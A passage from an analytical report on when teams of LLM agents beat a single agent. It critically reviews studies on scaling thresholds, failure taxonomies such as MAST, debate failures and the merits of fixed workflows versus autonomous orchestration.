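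Organization itself seems to have helped here, because spending was equal and the single agent had stopped making progress. But Cao and colleagues ran each system only twice and reported the better run. The tasks also suit this kind of supervision unusually well. Unlike the investor's report, they produce a speed measurement after every attempt, which shows whether the work has stalled.

The same study also makes a rare comparison with procedures designed by people. Each run on the DeepSeek kernel had a budget of $800. The supervised team reached 0.72 and 0.69 times the expert speed in its two runs. K-Search, which has two fixed roles, reached 0.60 both times, and CUDAForge, another system built for this work, reached 0.45 and 0.28. A further test with a fixed team of four is harder to use because the paper reports its result as 0.31 in one place and 55% in another.

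Nobody seems to have published an equal-budget comparison of one agent with a team on web research, the task on which Anthropic reported its 90.2% gain, so it is unknown how much of that gain would remain at equal spending. Such a comparison would have to give the single agent the same budget as the team and a way to condense its history when the context fills up. The *IterResearch* results suggest that the single agent might do well.

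## Which tasks gain from several agents and which lose

Teams of agents did worse than one agent on multi-hop questions and better on GPU kernels, so the kind of task matters as well as the budget. Kim and colleagues ran the largest study of which tasks favor a team, released in December 2025 and since revised. The latest version covers 260 configurations, each combining one model from OpenAI, Google or Anthropic with one arrangement of agents and one benchmark.

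### Five arrangements chosen by the researchers

- *Single*: one agent works in one loop, for at most ten iterations.
- *Independent*: three agents attempt the task without contact, and a last step combines their answers.
- *Centralized*: an orchestrator divides the task among three subagents and reviews what they return, for up to five rounds. The subagents have no contact with each other.
- *Decentralized*: three agents debate as equals for three rounds and settle on an answer.
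- *Hybrid*: an orchestrator directs the subagents, which can also exchange a limited number of messages.

The researchers set the number of agents, the number of rounds and which agents could contact each other. In two of the arrangements, an orchestrator model chose the subtasks, but it couldn't start a fourth subagent or decide to do the whole job alone. The study therefore measures the effect of dividing the work but doesn't test whether a model or a person should plan the division.

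### What the researchers held equal

Every arrangement had the same tools and task prompts. Kim and colleagues say they also matched the maximum total iterations and the total reasoning tokens, which averaged 4,800 per trial. This is hard to reconcile with the paper's listed settings, which allow 10 iterations for a single agent, 27 for a decentralized team (three agents, three rounds, three iterations each) and 45 for centralized subagents. The teams also took more turns in practice. The success rates below are averages over the study's first four benchmarks.

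| Arrangement | Turns per task | Overhead | Success rate | Turns per solved task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single | 7.2 | – | 46.6% | 15.5 |
| Independent | 11.4 | 58% | 37.0% | 30.8 |
| Decentralized | 26.1 | 263% | 47.7% | 54.7 |
| Centralized | 27.7 | 285% | 46.3% | 59.8 |
| Hybrid | 44.3 | 515% | 45.2% | 98.0 |

The overhead percentages that Kim and colleagues treat as extra tokens are increases in the number of turns. For the centralized team, the increase is (27.7 − 7.2) / 7.2 = 285%. The paper's figures for successes per token imply that the centralized team used about 3.1 times as many tokens per solved task as the single agent. Both could still have used the same number of reasoning tokens if the extra tokens came from messages and repeated context.

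*PACE* (Sajjadi Mohammadabadi, 2026), an audit of nine comparisons of this kind, classes the budgets in Kim and colleagues' study as approximately matched. It credits a team with a gain only if the single agent could use at least as many resources, and rules out a gain if the single agent did as well or better while using no more. By that standard, the teams' losses in the study are more trustworthy than their gains, because the teams apparently lost despite taking more turns.

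### Results on six benchmarks

The revision added SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench to the original four benchmarks. The table's averages for these two come from the published scores of nine models.

| Benchmark | Tasks | Single agent | Best team | Worst team |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finance Agent (financial analysis) | 50 | 34.9% | 63.1%, centralized | About 55%, independent |
| BrowseComp-Plus (web browsing) | 100 | 31.8% | 34.7%, decentralized | About 21%, independent |
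| Workbench (workplace tasks) | 100 | 62.9% | 66.4%, decentralized | About 56%, independent |
| PlanCraft (sequential planning) | 100 | 56.8% | 34.6%, hybrid | 17.0%, independent |
| SWE-bench Verified | 20 | 52.2% | 51.1%, hybrid | 44.4%, independent |
| Terminal-Bench | 20 | 34.4% | 35.0%, independent | 27.8%, centralized |

All four teams did much better than the single agent on financial analysis, the only benchmark with large gains. The centralized team had a relative gain of 80.8%. On PlanCraft, all four teams had relative losses of 39% to 70%. The best team's relative gain was 9.2% on web browsing and 5.7% on workplace tasks, or about three percentage points in each case. On the two coding benchmarks, the best team scored within about one percentage point of the single agent.

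A large gain on financial analysis can justify the extra turns. If the average turn counts apply to these tasks, then

- the single agent takes 7.2 / 0.349 = 20.6 turns per solved task;
- the centralized team takes 27.7 / 0.631 = 43.9 turns per solved task;
- each additional solved task takes (27.7 − 7.2) / (0.631 − 0.349) = 73 turns.

An additional solution therefore takes about 3.5 times as many turns as one of the single agent's. The same calculation for the decentralized team on web browsing gives about 650 turns per additional solution, or 29 times the single agent's 22.6. Few users would want a team at that rate, though a gain of three points on 100 tasks is too small for a precise estimate.

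A smaller experiment on BrowseComp-Plus mixed strong and weak models from the same company. In all three model families, a weak orchestrator with strong subagents scored two to five points higher than a strong orchestrator with weak subagents. Anthropic's research system used the stronger model as the orchestrator. The differences are small, but they give some reason to test a weak orchestrator with strong subagents before paying for an expensive orchestrator.

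### Why finance and planning differ

Kim and colleagues attribute the difference to whether the work can be divided. In financial analysis, one agent can study a company's revenue while another studies its costs and a third compares it with competitors. In PlanCraft, each action changes the materials available for the next, so an agent that plans the third step without knowing the result of the second is likely to plan for materials that no longer exist.

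The investor's report looks much more like the financial tasks, apart from the comparison at the end, which depends on all the other parts.

The explanation is plausible, but the study doesn't measure how divisible a task is. It gives each benchmark a complexity score, and the scores for finance and planning are almost the same, at 0.407 and 0.419. The score also depends partly on how much performance teams lost on that benchmark, so it can't independently explain the losses. Kim and colleagues suggest that teams stop improving performance above a score of about 0.40, yet the largest gain was on finance, at 0.407.

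Sajjadi Mohammadabadi uses the same theorem as Tran and Kiela to give a more precise condition. Messages between agents can add information about the answer only if some agents hold evidence that the others lack. For example, suppose three agents each see a different coin toss and must work out whether the total number of heads is odd. One or two tosses give no information about the answer, but all three determine it.

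But giving agents different evidence helps only if they recognize which facts matter, pass them on and combine them correctly. In an experiment in the audit, an open-weight model played several agents, each with part of the evidence for a four-way choice. After debating, the agents did worse than random guessing.

### The penalty on tool-heavy tasks

Kim and colleagues also fitted an equation to predict each configuration's success rate. Its inputs include the model's general capability, the numbers of agents and tools, the single agent's score and several measures of coordination. They put the inputs on a common scale so that their coefficients can be compared, and added interaction terms, which show how one input changes the effect of another.

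| | First version | Latest version |
|---|---|---|
| Configurations | 180 | 260 |
| Benchmarks | 4 | 6 |
| Single agent's score × number of agents | −0.408 | −0.236 |
| Error amplification × number of tools | −0.097 | 0.022 |
| Variance explained on held-out data | 51.3% | 37.3% |

One claim is that teams lose more performance on tasks with many tools, because each agent's share of the budget is too small to use the tools properly. The main evidence in the first version was a coefficient of −0.330 for the product of efficiency and the number of tools. Efficiency is the success rate divided by the number of turns relative to a single agent, so it is 0.466 for the single agent and 0.074 for the hybrid team.

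The sign of this coefficient is hard to reconcile with the explanation. A negative value means that efficiency matters less as the number of tools grows, which should favor the inefficient teams. Another coefficient, −0.141 for overhead multiplied by the number of tools, does fit the effect Kim and colleagues describe. But the raw results show no clear penalty for teams on tasks with more tools. The decentralized team was slightly ahead on Workbench, which has 16 tools, and the worst losses were on PlanCraft, which has only about four.

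The statistical evidence for this penalty is also weak. All configurations on one benchmark have the same number of tools, so 260 configurations provide only six cases for studying the effect of tool count. When Kim and colleagues corrected for this, the p-value for efficiency and tools rose from 0.002 to 0.205, well above the usual 0.05 threshold. They now call the penalty a directional pattern instead of a confirmed effect.

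### The 45% threshold

The study's best-known claim is that adding agents stops helping once a single agent succeeds on about 45% of tasks. The threshold comes from two coefficients. In the latest version, the coefficient for the number of agents is 0.040, and its interaction with the single agent's score is −0.236. The effect of more agents is therefore zero when

0.040 − 0.236z = 0,

where z is the single agent's score in standard deviations above the average. This gives z = 0.17, which Kim and colleagues convert to about 45%. They offer the threshold as a practical rule, not a universal law.

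The 45% threshold is close to the average single-agent score on the first four benchmarks, 46.6%, so a different choice of benchmarks might have moved it. The effect of the single-agent score is also hard to separate from that of task structure. Single agents scored below 45% on two of those four benchmarks, finance and web browsing, and the best team beat the single agent on both. PlanCraft had a high single-agent score and sequential tasks, and either could explain why teams did badly on it.

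One result from the first version goes against the rule. OpenAI's models averaged 46.5% alone on financial analysis, just above the threshold, and 79% in a centralized team. However, the published centralized averages for all three model families exceed the overall centralized average of 63.1%, which is impossible if they cover the same runs.

Correcting for having only six benchmarks raised the p-value for the interaction from 0.004 to 0.105. Kim and colleagues still call saturation their most robust finding, citing a corrected p-value of 0.004, but that value is for a different coefficient, the single agent's score by itself. That coefficient is positive, which mostly shows that tasks that are easy for one agent are also easy for a team. It doesn't show that adding agents to a strong single agent makes performance worse.

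Kim and colleagues tested the rule on SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench. In 15 of 16 combinations of model and benchmark, it correctly predicted whether the best of the four teams would beat the single agent. A developer, however, has to choose a team before seeing the results. If the average of the four teams replaces the best one, the published scores, which cover 18 combinations, give a different picture:

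| Single agent's score | Combinations | Average team did better | Average team did worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 45% | 9 | 6 | 3 |
| 45% or above | 9 | 0 | 9 |

In these results, the rule is more reliable for ruling out a team than for choosing one. All three exceptions were on Terminal-Bench.

Chance would also produce some of this pattern. Each score comes from only 20 tasks, with a margin of error of about 20 points either way. Suppose a single agent and a team would each solve half of such tasks in the long run. If the agent happens to solve 12 of the 20, the rule predicts that the team will do worse, and it probably will, because its expected score is only 10. If the agent solves 8, the rule predicts a gain and is again probably right. But chance can't explain why GPT-5 nano solved 5% of the SWE-bench tasks alone and at least 25% in every team.

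A simple model in *PACE* shows why some threshold is likely but may not be 45% everywhere. Suppose that in each round of discussion, an agent with a wrong answer corrects it with probability a, and an agent with a right answer abandons it with probability b. If a share p of the agents start out right, a round changes that share by

(1 − p)a − pb,

which is negative when p is above a / (a + b). If discussion corrects 30% of wrong answers and spoils 20% of right ones, the threshold is 60%. If it corrects only 10%, the threshold falls to 33%. The model assumes that an agent is no more likely to change its mind when all its peers disagree than when one does, which is unrealistic. Still, it suggests that the threshold depends on how well the agents judge each other's answers, and this will vary with the task and the model.

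### Error amplification

Kim and colleagues report that independent agents amplify errors 17.2 times and a centralized team 4.4 times, compared with 1.0 for a single agent. These factors cannot be ratios of task failure rates. The single agent fails on 53.4% of tasks, so a team that failed every time would fail only 1.9 times as often.

The first version defined the measure as a ratio of failure rates, which can't have produced these numbers. The latest version separates *trace-level* amplification from *task-level* amplification. The figures of 17.2 and 4.4 are trace-level and come from analyzing the recorded text of each run, called its execution trace. They describe errors the agents made during the run, many of which never reach the final answer or don't change whether it is right. Task-level amplification is based on final results. The last column below divides each arrangement's failure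 rate by the single agent's.

| Arrangement | Trace-level amplification | Ratio of final failure rates |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 17.2 | 1.18 |
| Decentralized | 7.8 | 0.98 |
| Hybrid | 5.1 | 1.03 |
| Centralized | 4.4 | 1.01 |

The decentralized team had more trace-level amplification than the centralized one but failed slightly less often. The trace measure is a poor guide to how often a buyer will get a wrong answer, though it may matter to someone who supervises the agents and reads their intermediate work.

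The types of error agents make are a better argument for an orchestrator. Single agents forgot or ignored something they had already established in 15.8% to 25.2% of cases, compared with 8.3% for centralized teams and 24.1% for independent agents. An orchestrator that reads everyone's results apparently notices what is missing. However, more communication also led to errors. The rate of errors from misunderstood messages and conflicts over who should do what was 12.4% in hybrid teams and 1.8% in centralized ones.

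In the first version, Kim and colleagues also claimed that errors spread more severely in tasks with many tools. The coefficient for this effect changed from −0.097 to 0.022 in the revision and is no longer distinguishable from zero.

### How well the equation predicts

To check the equation, Kim and colleagues repeatedly fitted it to four-fifths of the configurations and predicted the rest. In the latest version of the paper, it explained 37.3% of the variance in success rates. This rose to 41.3% when they replaced the general index of model capability with each model's average score as a single agent. In the first version, they claimed that the equation predicted results well on benchmarks left out of the fitting, but in the revision they acknowledge that it has difficulty predicting absolute success rates on an unfamiliar kind of task.

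They also report that the equation picks the best of the five arrangements for 87% of held-out configurations, compared with 20% for random choice. The equation can rank the arrangements correctly even when its predicted scores are wrong. But the held-out configurations came from benchmarks that the equation had already been fitted to, which makes the choice easier. For example, a developer who knows that every team scores lower than a single agent on PlanCraft can easily choose a single agent when testing another model on it.

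The equation did worse at predicting the best arrangement for three newer models on BrowseComp-Plus. It wrongly predicted a hybrid team for all three. Centralized and decentralized teams tied for best with GPT-5.2, a decentralized team was best with Gemini 3 Pro, and a centralized team was best with Gemini 3 Flash. A developer with a new model would do better to try two or three arrangements on a sample of real tasks than to rely on the equation.

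The coordination measures also contain less information than they seem to, because Kim and colleagues gave each arrangement a single value each for overhead, efficiency and error amplification, and applied these to every model and benchmark. A centralized team therefore has an overhead of 285% whether it is crafting objects in Minecraft or analyzing a company's accounts. The measures can't show whether a team that coordinated unusually well on a given task also scored unusually well.

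### Tests by other researchers

*Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Pay When Agents Serve Users?* tested the 45% rule on simulated customer service, a type of task that Kim and colleagues had not covered. It compared one agent with a centralized team over about 7,950 conversations for an airline, a shop and a telephone company. The team had an orchestrator that talked to the customer, an agent that used the database, and an adviser on company policy. They shared a token budget based on how many tokens the single agent used.

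The team did worse than the single agent in 12 of the 13 combinations of model and company that passed the basic validity checks, and tied in the other. On average, it was 28 points behind. In the two combinations where the rule predicted a gain, the team lost by 13 and 22 points. Without a budget limit, the team at best matched the single agent, while using 5.5 times as many tokens.

Only one agent can talk to the customer, and the others must wait for facts that the customer reveals gradually, so there is little to do in parallel. The extra agents were meant to prevent wrongful changes to the database, but they did not measurably reduce them. Instead, the team of agents often ran out of budget or failed to act.

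However, this team had a serious flaw. Its orchestrator planned without seeing the tool descriptions, and the database agent carried out only about a quarter of its orders for changes exactly as written. The researchers built a fix but didn't run the full test with it. The result also depended on which model played the customer. With a different one, the team gained 10 points in a combination near the threshold. The test is a reason to doubt that the 45% rule holds for customer service, but it can't show that a well-built team would also lose, or establish whether the team's disadvantage grows with the single agent's ability.

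Other researchers dispute how large a useful team can be. Kim and colleagues found that the number of turns grows faster than the number of agents, and concluded that a fixed budget leaves each agent too little room to reason once there are more than three or four. Their formula predicts 69 turns for six agents and 157 for ten. In their own experiment with larger teams, however, Gemini 2.0 Flash did best with seven agents.

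*Scaling Multi-Agent Intelligence with Substrate-Centric Coordination* (2026) reports gains from adding agents, up to a total of 128. In its design, nobody assigns jobs, and agents publish findings to a shared store where others can build on them. The researchers attribute the poor returns of earlier large teams to agents reading too much of each other's output. In their system, one agent that fails at every step does almost no harm, because no other agent is waiting for it. The gains suggest that Kim and colleagues' limit applies to the arrangements they tested and not to teams in general, but they don't show that 128 agents are worth their cost.

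### What each position can claim

The evidence for using a single agent is strongest on tasks where each step changes the conditions for the next, as in PlanCraft. Every team did much worse than the single agent there, despite taking more turns. Customer service is probably similar, though the only test of it was flawed. On software repair, command-line work and ordinary workplace tasks, the best team scored within a few points of the single agent, so a buyer has little reason to pay for several times as many turns.

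Using several agents can improve results on work like financial analysis, which has separate parts and on which one agent often fails. But a fixed workflow might achieve much of the same gain when people can name the parts beforehand, so the improvement doesn't show whether an autonomous team or a fixed workflow is the better choice.

Of the six benchmarks, BrowseComp-Plus is the closest to the open-ended research for which Anthropic recommends autonomous teams, and the best fixed team gained only 2.9 points on it. Kim and colleagues did not test whether a lead agent that could choose its own team would gain more.

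## How multi-agent systems fail, and whether a fixed procedure helps

Success rates show how often a team of agents loses to a single agent. To find out what goes wrong, researchers read the execution traces of individual runs. Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025) did this for several popular multi-agent frameworks in *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* and sorted the failures into a taxonomy called MAST. They released the paper in March 2025 and have revised it since.

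### How the researchers built the taxonomy

In Cemri and colleagues' study, annotators read more than 150 traces from five frameworks and noted each problem they found, without starting from a list of expected failures. They compared new notes with earlier ones until further traces added nothing new. Traces averaged more than 15,000 lines, and each annotator spent more than 20 hours on the work.

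Three annotators then tested whether they would apply the categories in the same way. They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa,

κ = (p₀ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ),

where p₀ is the observed rate of agreement and pₑ is the rate expected by chance. Perfect agreement gives 1, and agreement no better than chance gives 0. On the first five traces kappa was only 0.24, so the annotators rewrote, merged and split the categories. On two further sets of five traces it was 0.92 and 0.84. The published figure of 0.88 is the average of these two, so it rests on ten traces.

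Because reading by hand is slow, the researchers had OpenAI's o1 model label the remaining traces. In a test, o1 matched 94% of the human labels from the last round, with a kappa of 0.77. However, the other published figures imply that only about 16% of those labels marked a failure, so a judge that never reported one would have matched about 84%. The model missed 23% of the failures that people had marked, and about 17% of the failures it reported were false alarms. Agreement was 0.79 on traces from two more frameworks, which the researchers had not used to develop the categories.

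The dataset grew quickly. The April 2025 version of *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* covers just over 200 traces from seven frameworks, and the paper's conference abstract mentions more than 1,000. A tutorial that Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025) posted in November reports more than 1,600. Stanford AIMS Lab's *MAST (Multi-Agent System Failure Taxonomy)*, a database entry, lists 1,242 traces, all labelled by o1. A larger sample reduces random error, but it can't correct any mistakes that the labelling model makes consistently.

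### Failure rates of the frameworks

Cemri and colleagues published failure rates for six of the seven frameworks, which ran on GPT-4o and Claude 3 models. They published none for the seventh, OpenManus.

| Framework | How it organizes the work | Benchmark | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| AppWorld | A supervisor directs agents for separate services, such as email and music | Test-C | 86.7% |
| HyperAgent | A planner directs a navigator, an editor and an executor | SWE-bench Lite | 74.7% |
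| ChatDev | Agents play roles in a software company, phase by phase | ProgramDev | 66.7% |
| Magentic-One | A central agent directs specialists | GAIA | 62.0% |
| MetaGPT | Roles in a software company form an assembly line | ProgramDev | 60.0% |
| AG2 | A toolkit for building agents that converse | OlympiadBench | 41.0% |

The benchmarks differ in difficulty, so the table can't be used to rank the frameworks. Still, ChatDev failed on two thirds of the tasks in ProgramDev, which asks for simple programs with many examples online, such as tic-tac-toe, chess and Sudoku. HyperAgent solved 25.3% of SWE-bench Lite and Agentless, the three-phase workflow described earlier, solved 32.0%, but the two may have used different models.

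The researchers give no rates for a single agent on the same tasks, so the figures show that these frameworks were unreliable but not whether dividing the work was the cause.

### The fourteen failure modes

MAST sorts failures into three groups. *System design* failures come from how people set up the roles, prompts and memory. *Misalignment between agents* covers breakdowns in coordination during the run. *Verification* failures leave errors uncaught at the end or stop the task too soon.

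| Group | Failure mode | Share | Earlier share |
|---|---|---|---|
| System design | Disobeys the task's requirements | 11.0% | 15.2% |
| | Disobeys its assigned role | 0.5% | 1.6% |
| | Repeats steps | 17.1% | 11.5% |
| | Loses earlier conversation | 3.3% | 2.4% |
| | Doesn't recognize when to stop | 9.8% | 6.5% |
| | *All system design* | *41.8%* | *37.2%* |
| Misalignment | Restarts the conversation | 2.3% | 5.5% |
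| | Guesses instead of asking for clarification | 11.7% | 2.1% |
| | Drifts away from the task | 7.2% | 5.5% |
| | Withholds information | 1.7% | 6.0% |
| | Ignores another agent's input | 0.2% | 4.7% |
| | Acts against its own reasoning | 14.0% | 7.6% |
| | *All misalignment* | *36.9%* | *31.4%* |
| Verification | Ends the task too early | 7.8% | 8.6% |
| | Checks nothing, or only part of the work | 6.8% | 9.2% |
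| | Checks incorrectly | 6.7% | 13.6% |
| | *All verification* | *21.3%* | *31.4%* |

These percentages are shares of all recorded failures, and one run can contain several. They are consistent with a total of about 600 failures, in which case the smallest category, ignoring another agent's input, would be a single failure.

Both columns come from the April 2025 paper. The first gives its main results, and the second is from a diagram of the method that apparently still shows results from the smaller, earlier set of traces. The shares changed a lot between the earlier results and the main ones. Guessing instead of asking rose from 2.1% to 11.7%, and incorrect checking fell by half. Developers shouldn't rely on the exact order of the modes, since adding some traces and frameworks changed it.

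In one trace, AppWorld's supervisor told its phone agent to log in with an email address and a password. The phone agent read in the documentation that the username had to be the account's phone number, but tried the email address anyway. When the login failed, it reported only that the credentials were wrong. The attempts continued, and the task failed. Cemri and colleagues classify this as withholding information, but the phone agent also acted against what it had read and the supervisor failed to ask for clarification, so assigning a failure to one mode seems to take some judgement.

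In another trace, an agent disobeyed its instructions. The researchers asked ChatDev for a standard Wordle game with a daily five-letter word, and got one with a small, fixed list of words. When they explicitly asked for a new random word each day and no fixed list, ChatDev still used one, and the new version also accepted invalid input.

A review step may not be enough to catch errors. ChatDev's chess program passed every review but accepted illegal moves, because the reviewing agent checked things like whether the code compiled and had comments, and never tested the program against the rules of chess.

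MAST leaves out waste that doesn't affect whether the answer is correct, though a buyer would still pay for it. When asked for the first ten songs on a playlist, two AppWorld agents spent ten rounds of conversation fetching one song at a time, although a single request could have returned all ten. Cemri and colleagues say such detours sometimes multiply cost or running time by ten or more.

### Repairs to ChatDev

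Cemri and colleagues tried two repairs on ChatDev, keeping the model and the user's request the same. Clearer descriptions of each agent's role raised the success rate by 9.4 percentage points. Changing the structure to check whether the program met the task's overall aim, in addition to the existing code checks, raised it by 15.6 points.

Both gains are consistent with a test set of 32 programs, on which they would amount to three and five extra successes. ChatDev's success rate before the repairs was probably 25%, since the paper elsewhere gives its failure rate as 75% instead of 66.7%. If so, ChatDev still failed on about 59% of the programs after the better repair. The researchers also changed AG2, which already did well on its tasks and improved only slightly.

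Cemri and colleagues report a larger gain in their November tutorial. They used MAST to diagnose a simple multi-agent system, then replaced a redundant agent with one the system lacked and let the agents remember earlier work. Performance rose by 53% with the same model. This was a single demonstration of their own diagnostic tool, so it shows that a badly designed system can improve a lot, but not how much a typical system would improve.

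One repair to ChatDev tightened the agents' roles, and the other added a compulsory step. Neither gave the agents more freedom, which makes them relevant to the dispute over fixed workflows. ChatDev's procedure was already fixed, and it worked better once people had designed it more carefully.

### Would better models be enough?

Cemri and colleagues conjecture that better models alone will not remove all these failures. They compare teams of agents to human organizations, which can fail badly even when their members are highly capable. Their main evidence is that ChatDev improved while its model stayed the same.

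That evidence shows design matters, but a stronger model might have prevented the same failures without any change in design. Testing the conjecture would require keeping the design constant and replacing the model. The Wordle example has a similar weakness. The researchers blame ChatDev's design because a clearer request didn't help, but they don't report whether the same model, asked directly, would have written the game correctly.

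Several failure modes also look like weaknesses of a single model. An agent working alone can fail to follow the task instructions, take actions that don't match its reasoning or check something incorrectly, and these three modes make up 31.6% of the recorded failures. Better models would probably reduce them. The conjecture is more convincing for failures that depend on the information available to an agent. Even the most capable supervisor can't work out that a username must be a phone number if it isn't given that rule and can't read the documentation, although it would be more likely than a weaker one to request the missing information.

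### What a fixed procedure could prevent

Several of the frameworks in MAST have little autonomy, which limits its value as evidence against autonomous agents, though people sometimes cite it that way. ChatDev and MetaGPT are fixed workflows. *MASLab* (Huang, Ye and colleagues, 2025), a collection of multi-agent methods rebuilt in shared code, also classes both as fixed in their roles and in who passes work to whom. In AppWorld, HyperAgent and Magentic-One, a central agent directs the work, but people chose the specialists it can call on. Judging by the descriptions in the MAST paper, none of its seven frameworks lets a lead agent decide how many subagents to start, whereas Anthropic's research system does.

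MAST therefore mainly covers failures that can occur when agents share a job, and only partly covers those that occur when a model plans it. It also doesn't list the conflicting unstated decisions that worried Yan as a separate failure mode, perhaps because agents in most of these frameworks take turns instead of working in parallel.

The failure modes can still be sorted by what would probably happen if code, rather than a model, controlled the order of the steps. The sorting below is a judgement based on their definitions, and Cemri and colleagues did not test it.

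| Likely effect of a fixed procedure | Failure modes | Share | Earlier share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Could prevent | Repeating steps, losing or restarting the conversation, not recognizing when to stop, ending too early, disobeying a role | 40.9% | 36.1% |
| Leaves mostly alone | Disobeying the task, acting against reasoning, drifting, incomplete checks, incorrect checks | 45.6% | 51.1% |
| Might worsen | Guessing instead of asking, withholding information, ignoring input | 13.5% | 12.8% |

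Individual failure modes changed a lot between the two sets of traces, but these totals changed much less. In either set, a fixed procedure could prevent at most about two fifths of the recorded failures.

Code can prevent those failures because it keeps count. In the investor's workflow, it would process company twelve once, pass the same figures to every step that needs them, and stop after the thirtieth company. Frameworks with a central agent seem especially prone to these failures. Cemri and colleagues single out repeated steps in HyperAgent and OpenManus, and runs that end too early in AppWorld. They also attribute some repetition to rigid settings for the number of turns, which can keep agents talking after they have finished, so a fixed procedure prevents repetition only if somebody has chosen a sensible number of steps.

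A fixed procedure doesn't prevent failures within a step. Code can ensure that a model checks each paragraph against the annual report, but not that the check will catch a wrong figure. ChatDev and MetaGPT both have explicit checks and generally had fewer failures than frameworks without them. The researchers credit the checks, though the fixed order of work or the easier tasks could also explain the difference.

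A fixed procedure might make the remaining failures worse because it limits what agents can pass to each other and when. For example, the extraction step might find two revenue figures for company eight, one for continuing operations and one for the whole group. If the workflow has no step for asking which one the investor wants, the model has to pick one without that information. If the output has room for only one number, nothing passed to the next step will show that there were two.

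A fixed order can also lead later agents to rely on earlier results without checking them. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes a sequence of agents that estimated a probability. The later agents never checked whether the earlier ones had found substantial evidence, and the last one gave a confident estimate. The paper also describes a group of agents that criticized each other's work until a correct minority view disappeared, so replacing the sequence with a discussion would not necessarily have helped. These are single cases and don't show how common either problem is.

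### Formatting failures

Letting a model choose the agents adds a kind of failure that doesn't occur when people choose them in advance, as in a fixed workflow. In some methods, a model lists the agents it wants to recruit, and software reads the list and starts them. Huang and colleagues found formatting errors at this step. If the software can't read the list, it can't start the agents, even if the model chose them well.

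An answer's format can also affect whether researchers count it as a failure. AgentVerse, one of the methods that choose roles during the run, scored 79.0% on MATH, a set of mathematics problems, when a language model compared its answers with the correct ones, but 25.6% under a stricter set of text-matching rules. Huang and colleagues found that scoring by language models agreed with human judgement over 98% of the time, while scoring by rules agreed at most 65% of the time. Many of the failures recorded under the rules were therefore correct answers in an unexpected form. One method fell from first place to tenth when the scoring changed, so older comparisons of multi-agent systems may partly reflect how well each system's output suited the scoring rules.

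### Adding structure to an agent

MAST also describes some problems of agents that work alone. *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (Jha, Arora and colleagues, January 2026) applied it to single agents that diagnosed faults in computer services. The agents frequently abandoned their plans, repeated tool calls and made syntax errors. Repeating steps is the most common failure mode in MAST, so many of the failures that seem to come from teamwork may also occur in single agents.

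The agents were also inconsistent from run to run. An agent using Gemini 3 Flash, the best model tested, found the right diagnosis in at least one run for 89% of the scenarios, in most runs for 74%, and in every run for only 51%.

Jha and colleagues then moved control of the investigation from the model to ordinary software. The software keeps a list of components to examine and gives the model the logs for one component at a time. The model labels that component as healthy, the origin of the fault, or a symptom of a fault elsewhere, or it defers judgement. When a label changes, the software puts the neighbouring components back on the list. It stops when the list is empty or the budget runs out.

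Suppose a database runs out of memory. The model may first label the database as the origin because its logs show a severe error. If a later message shows that another service has been sending the database far too many requests, the model can change the label to symptom. A single agent that blamed the database early might never reconsider.

This design averaged seven times the single agents' score on a measure that requires the right diagnosis in most runs. It is close to a fixed workflow as this report uses the term, since people wrote the rules for what happens next, although the model can propose components to examine. The gain can't be attributed to fixed control alone, because the design also uses a map of how the components depend on each other and a method for revising earlier labels. The result suggests that fixed control can reduce repetition and abandoned plans, at least when people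 already know how an investigation should proceed.

### Failures in debates

Pitre, Hou and colleagues report in *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (October 2026) that structure helped much less in debates. They ran 7,300 tasks with open-weight models ranging from 3 billion parameters to GPT-OSS-120B. About half ended with a wrong answer, and 3,211 of those had gone through more than one round. A language model helped build a taxonomy from these failures and label them, and its labels agreed well with human annotators' labels on a sample.

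The most common problems were failing to correct an error, which occurred in 94.9% of the failed debates, and reaching agreement badly, which occurred in 83.4%. The first figure is high partly by definition, since a debate that ends with a wrong answer has not corrected its errors. A more informative comparison is with 500 successful debates, 91.2% of which also contained at least one error. This fits the earlier finding that errors during a run are a poor predictor of its final result.

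| Problem | Successful debates | Failed debates |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning error | 35% | 35% |
| Misused tool or evidence | 39% | 38% |
| Agreement reached too early | 20% | 71% |
| Wrong framing that persisted | 8% | 60% |

Reasoning errors were equally common in both groups. In most failed debates, agents settled on an answer too soon or never questioned a wrong interpretation of the task. Trouble often began in the second round, when agents first saw each other's answers.

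Pitre and colleagues also changed one feature of the debates at a time. Giving the agents explicit roles had no detectable effect. Putting one agent in charge made the group switch between answers less often but didn't reduce failures overall, and neither did increasing the number of agents from three to seven. Letting the agents retrieve documents cut failures on two sets of multi-hop questions from 74.6% to 36.4%.

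These results are hard to reconcile with the gain from clearer roles in ChatDev. They may differ because ChatDev's roles divide the work, while agents in a debate all answer the same question. For developers whose agents only answer questions, Pitre and colleagues' results suggest spending money on better evidence before adding agents or a more elaborate hierarchy.

### Whether the mix of failures has changed

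It is still unclear whether stronger models fail in different ways. Pitre and colleagues found that early agreement, wrong framing and ignored corrections did not change significantly with the choice of model, which gives Cemri and colleagues' conjecture some support. But they compared open-weight models, and one of the weaker models did fail more often overall, mainly by drifting away from good answers. Jha and colleagues found that newer models rarely ignored evidence in their context. Their agents more often failed because they never found the evidence. This is some reason to expect models to get better at using the information they are given, but the study tested single agents, so it provides little evidence about how well newer models use information from other agents.

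Later taxonomies also divide failures differently, so their shares can't be compared with MAST's. The survey *Beyond Individual Intelligence* (2026) describes one that covers only handoffs between agents and has four types of failure: missing data, references that change meaning, corrupted messages, and agents that lack a needed ability.

The arrangement of the agents can also change the mix of failures. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) studies agents that keep private information and work for different people. It argues that agents lose the conversation, restart it or repeat steps only when they share a process, so these failures don't occur when each agent has its own context. They account for 22.8% of the failures in MAST. In their place, the paper adds problems such as a team never discovering what one of its members can do. The claim about repetition seems too strong,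 since Jha and colleagues' single agents had their own contexts and still repeated tool calls.

Nobody seems to have published a direct test. That would mean running the same frameworks, unchanged, on the same tasks with GPT-4o and with a 2026 model, then having people label both sets of traces without knowing which model produced them.

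## Fixed and autonomous systems tested on the same tasks

The most direct way to measure what a system loses by following a fixed plan is to compare it with an autonomous system on the same tasks, with the same model, tools and budget. No published study seems to meet all of these conditions, but several meet some of them.

### Ten benchmarks with one model

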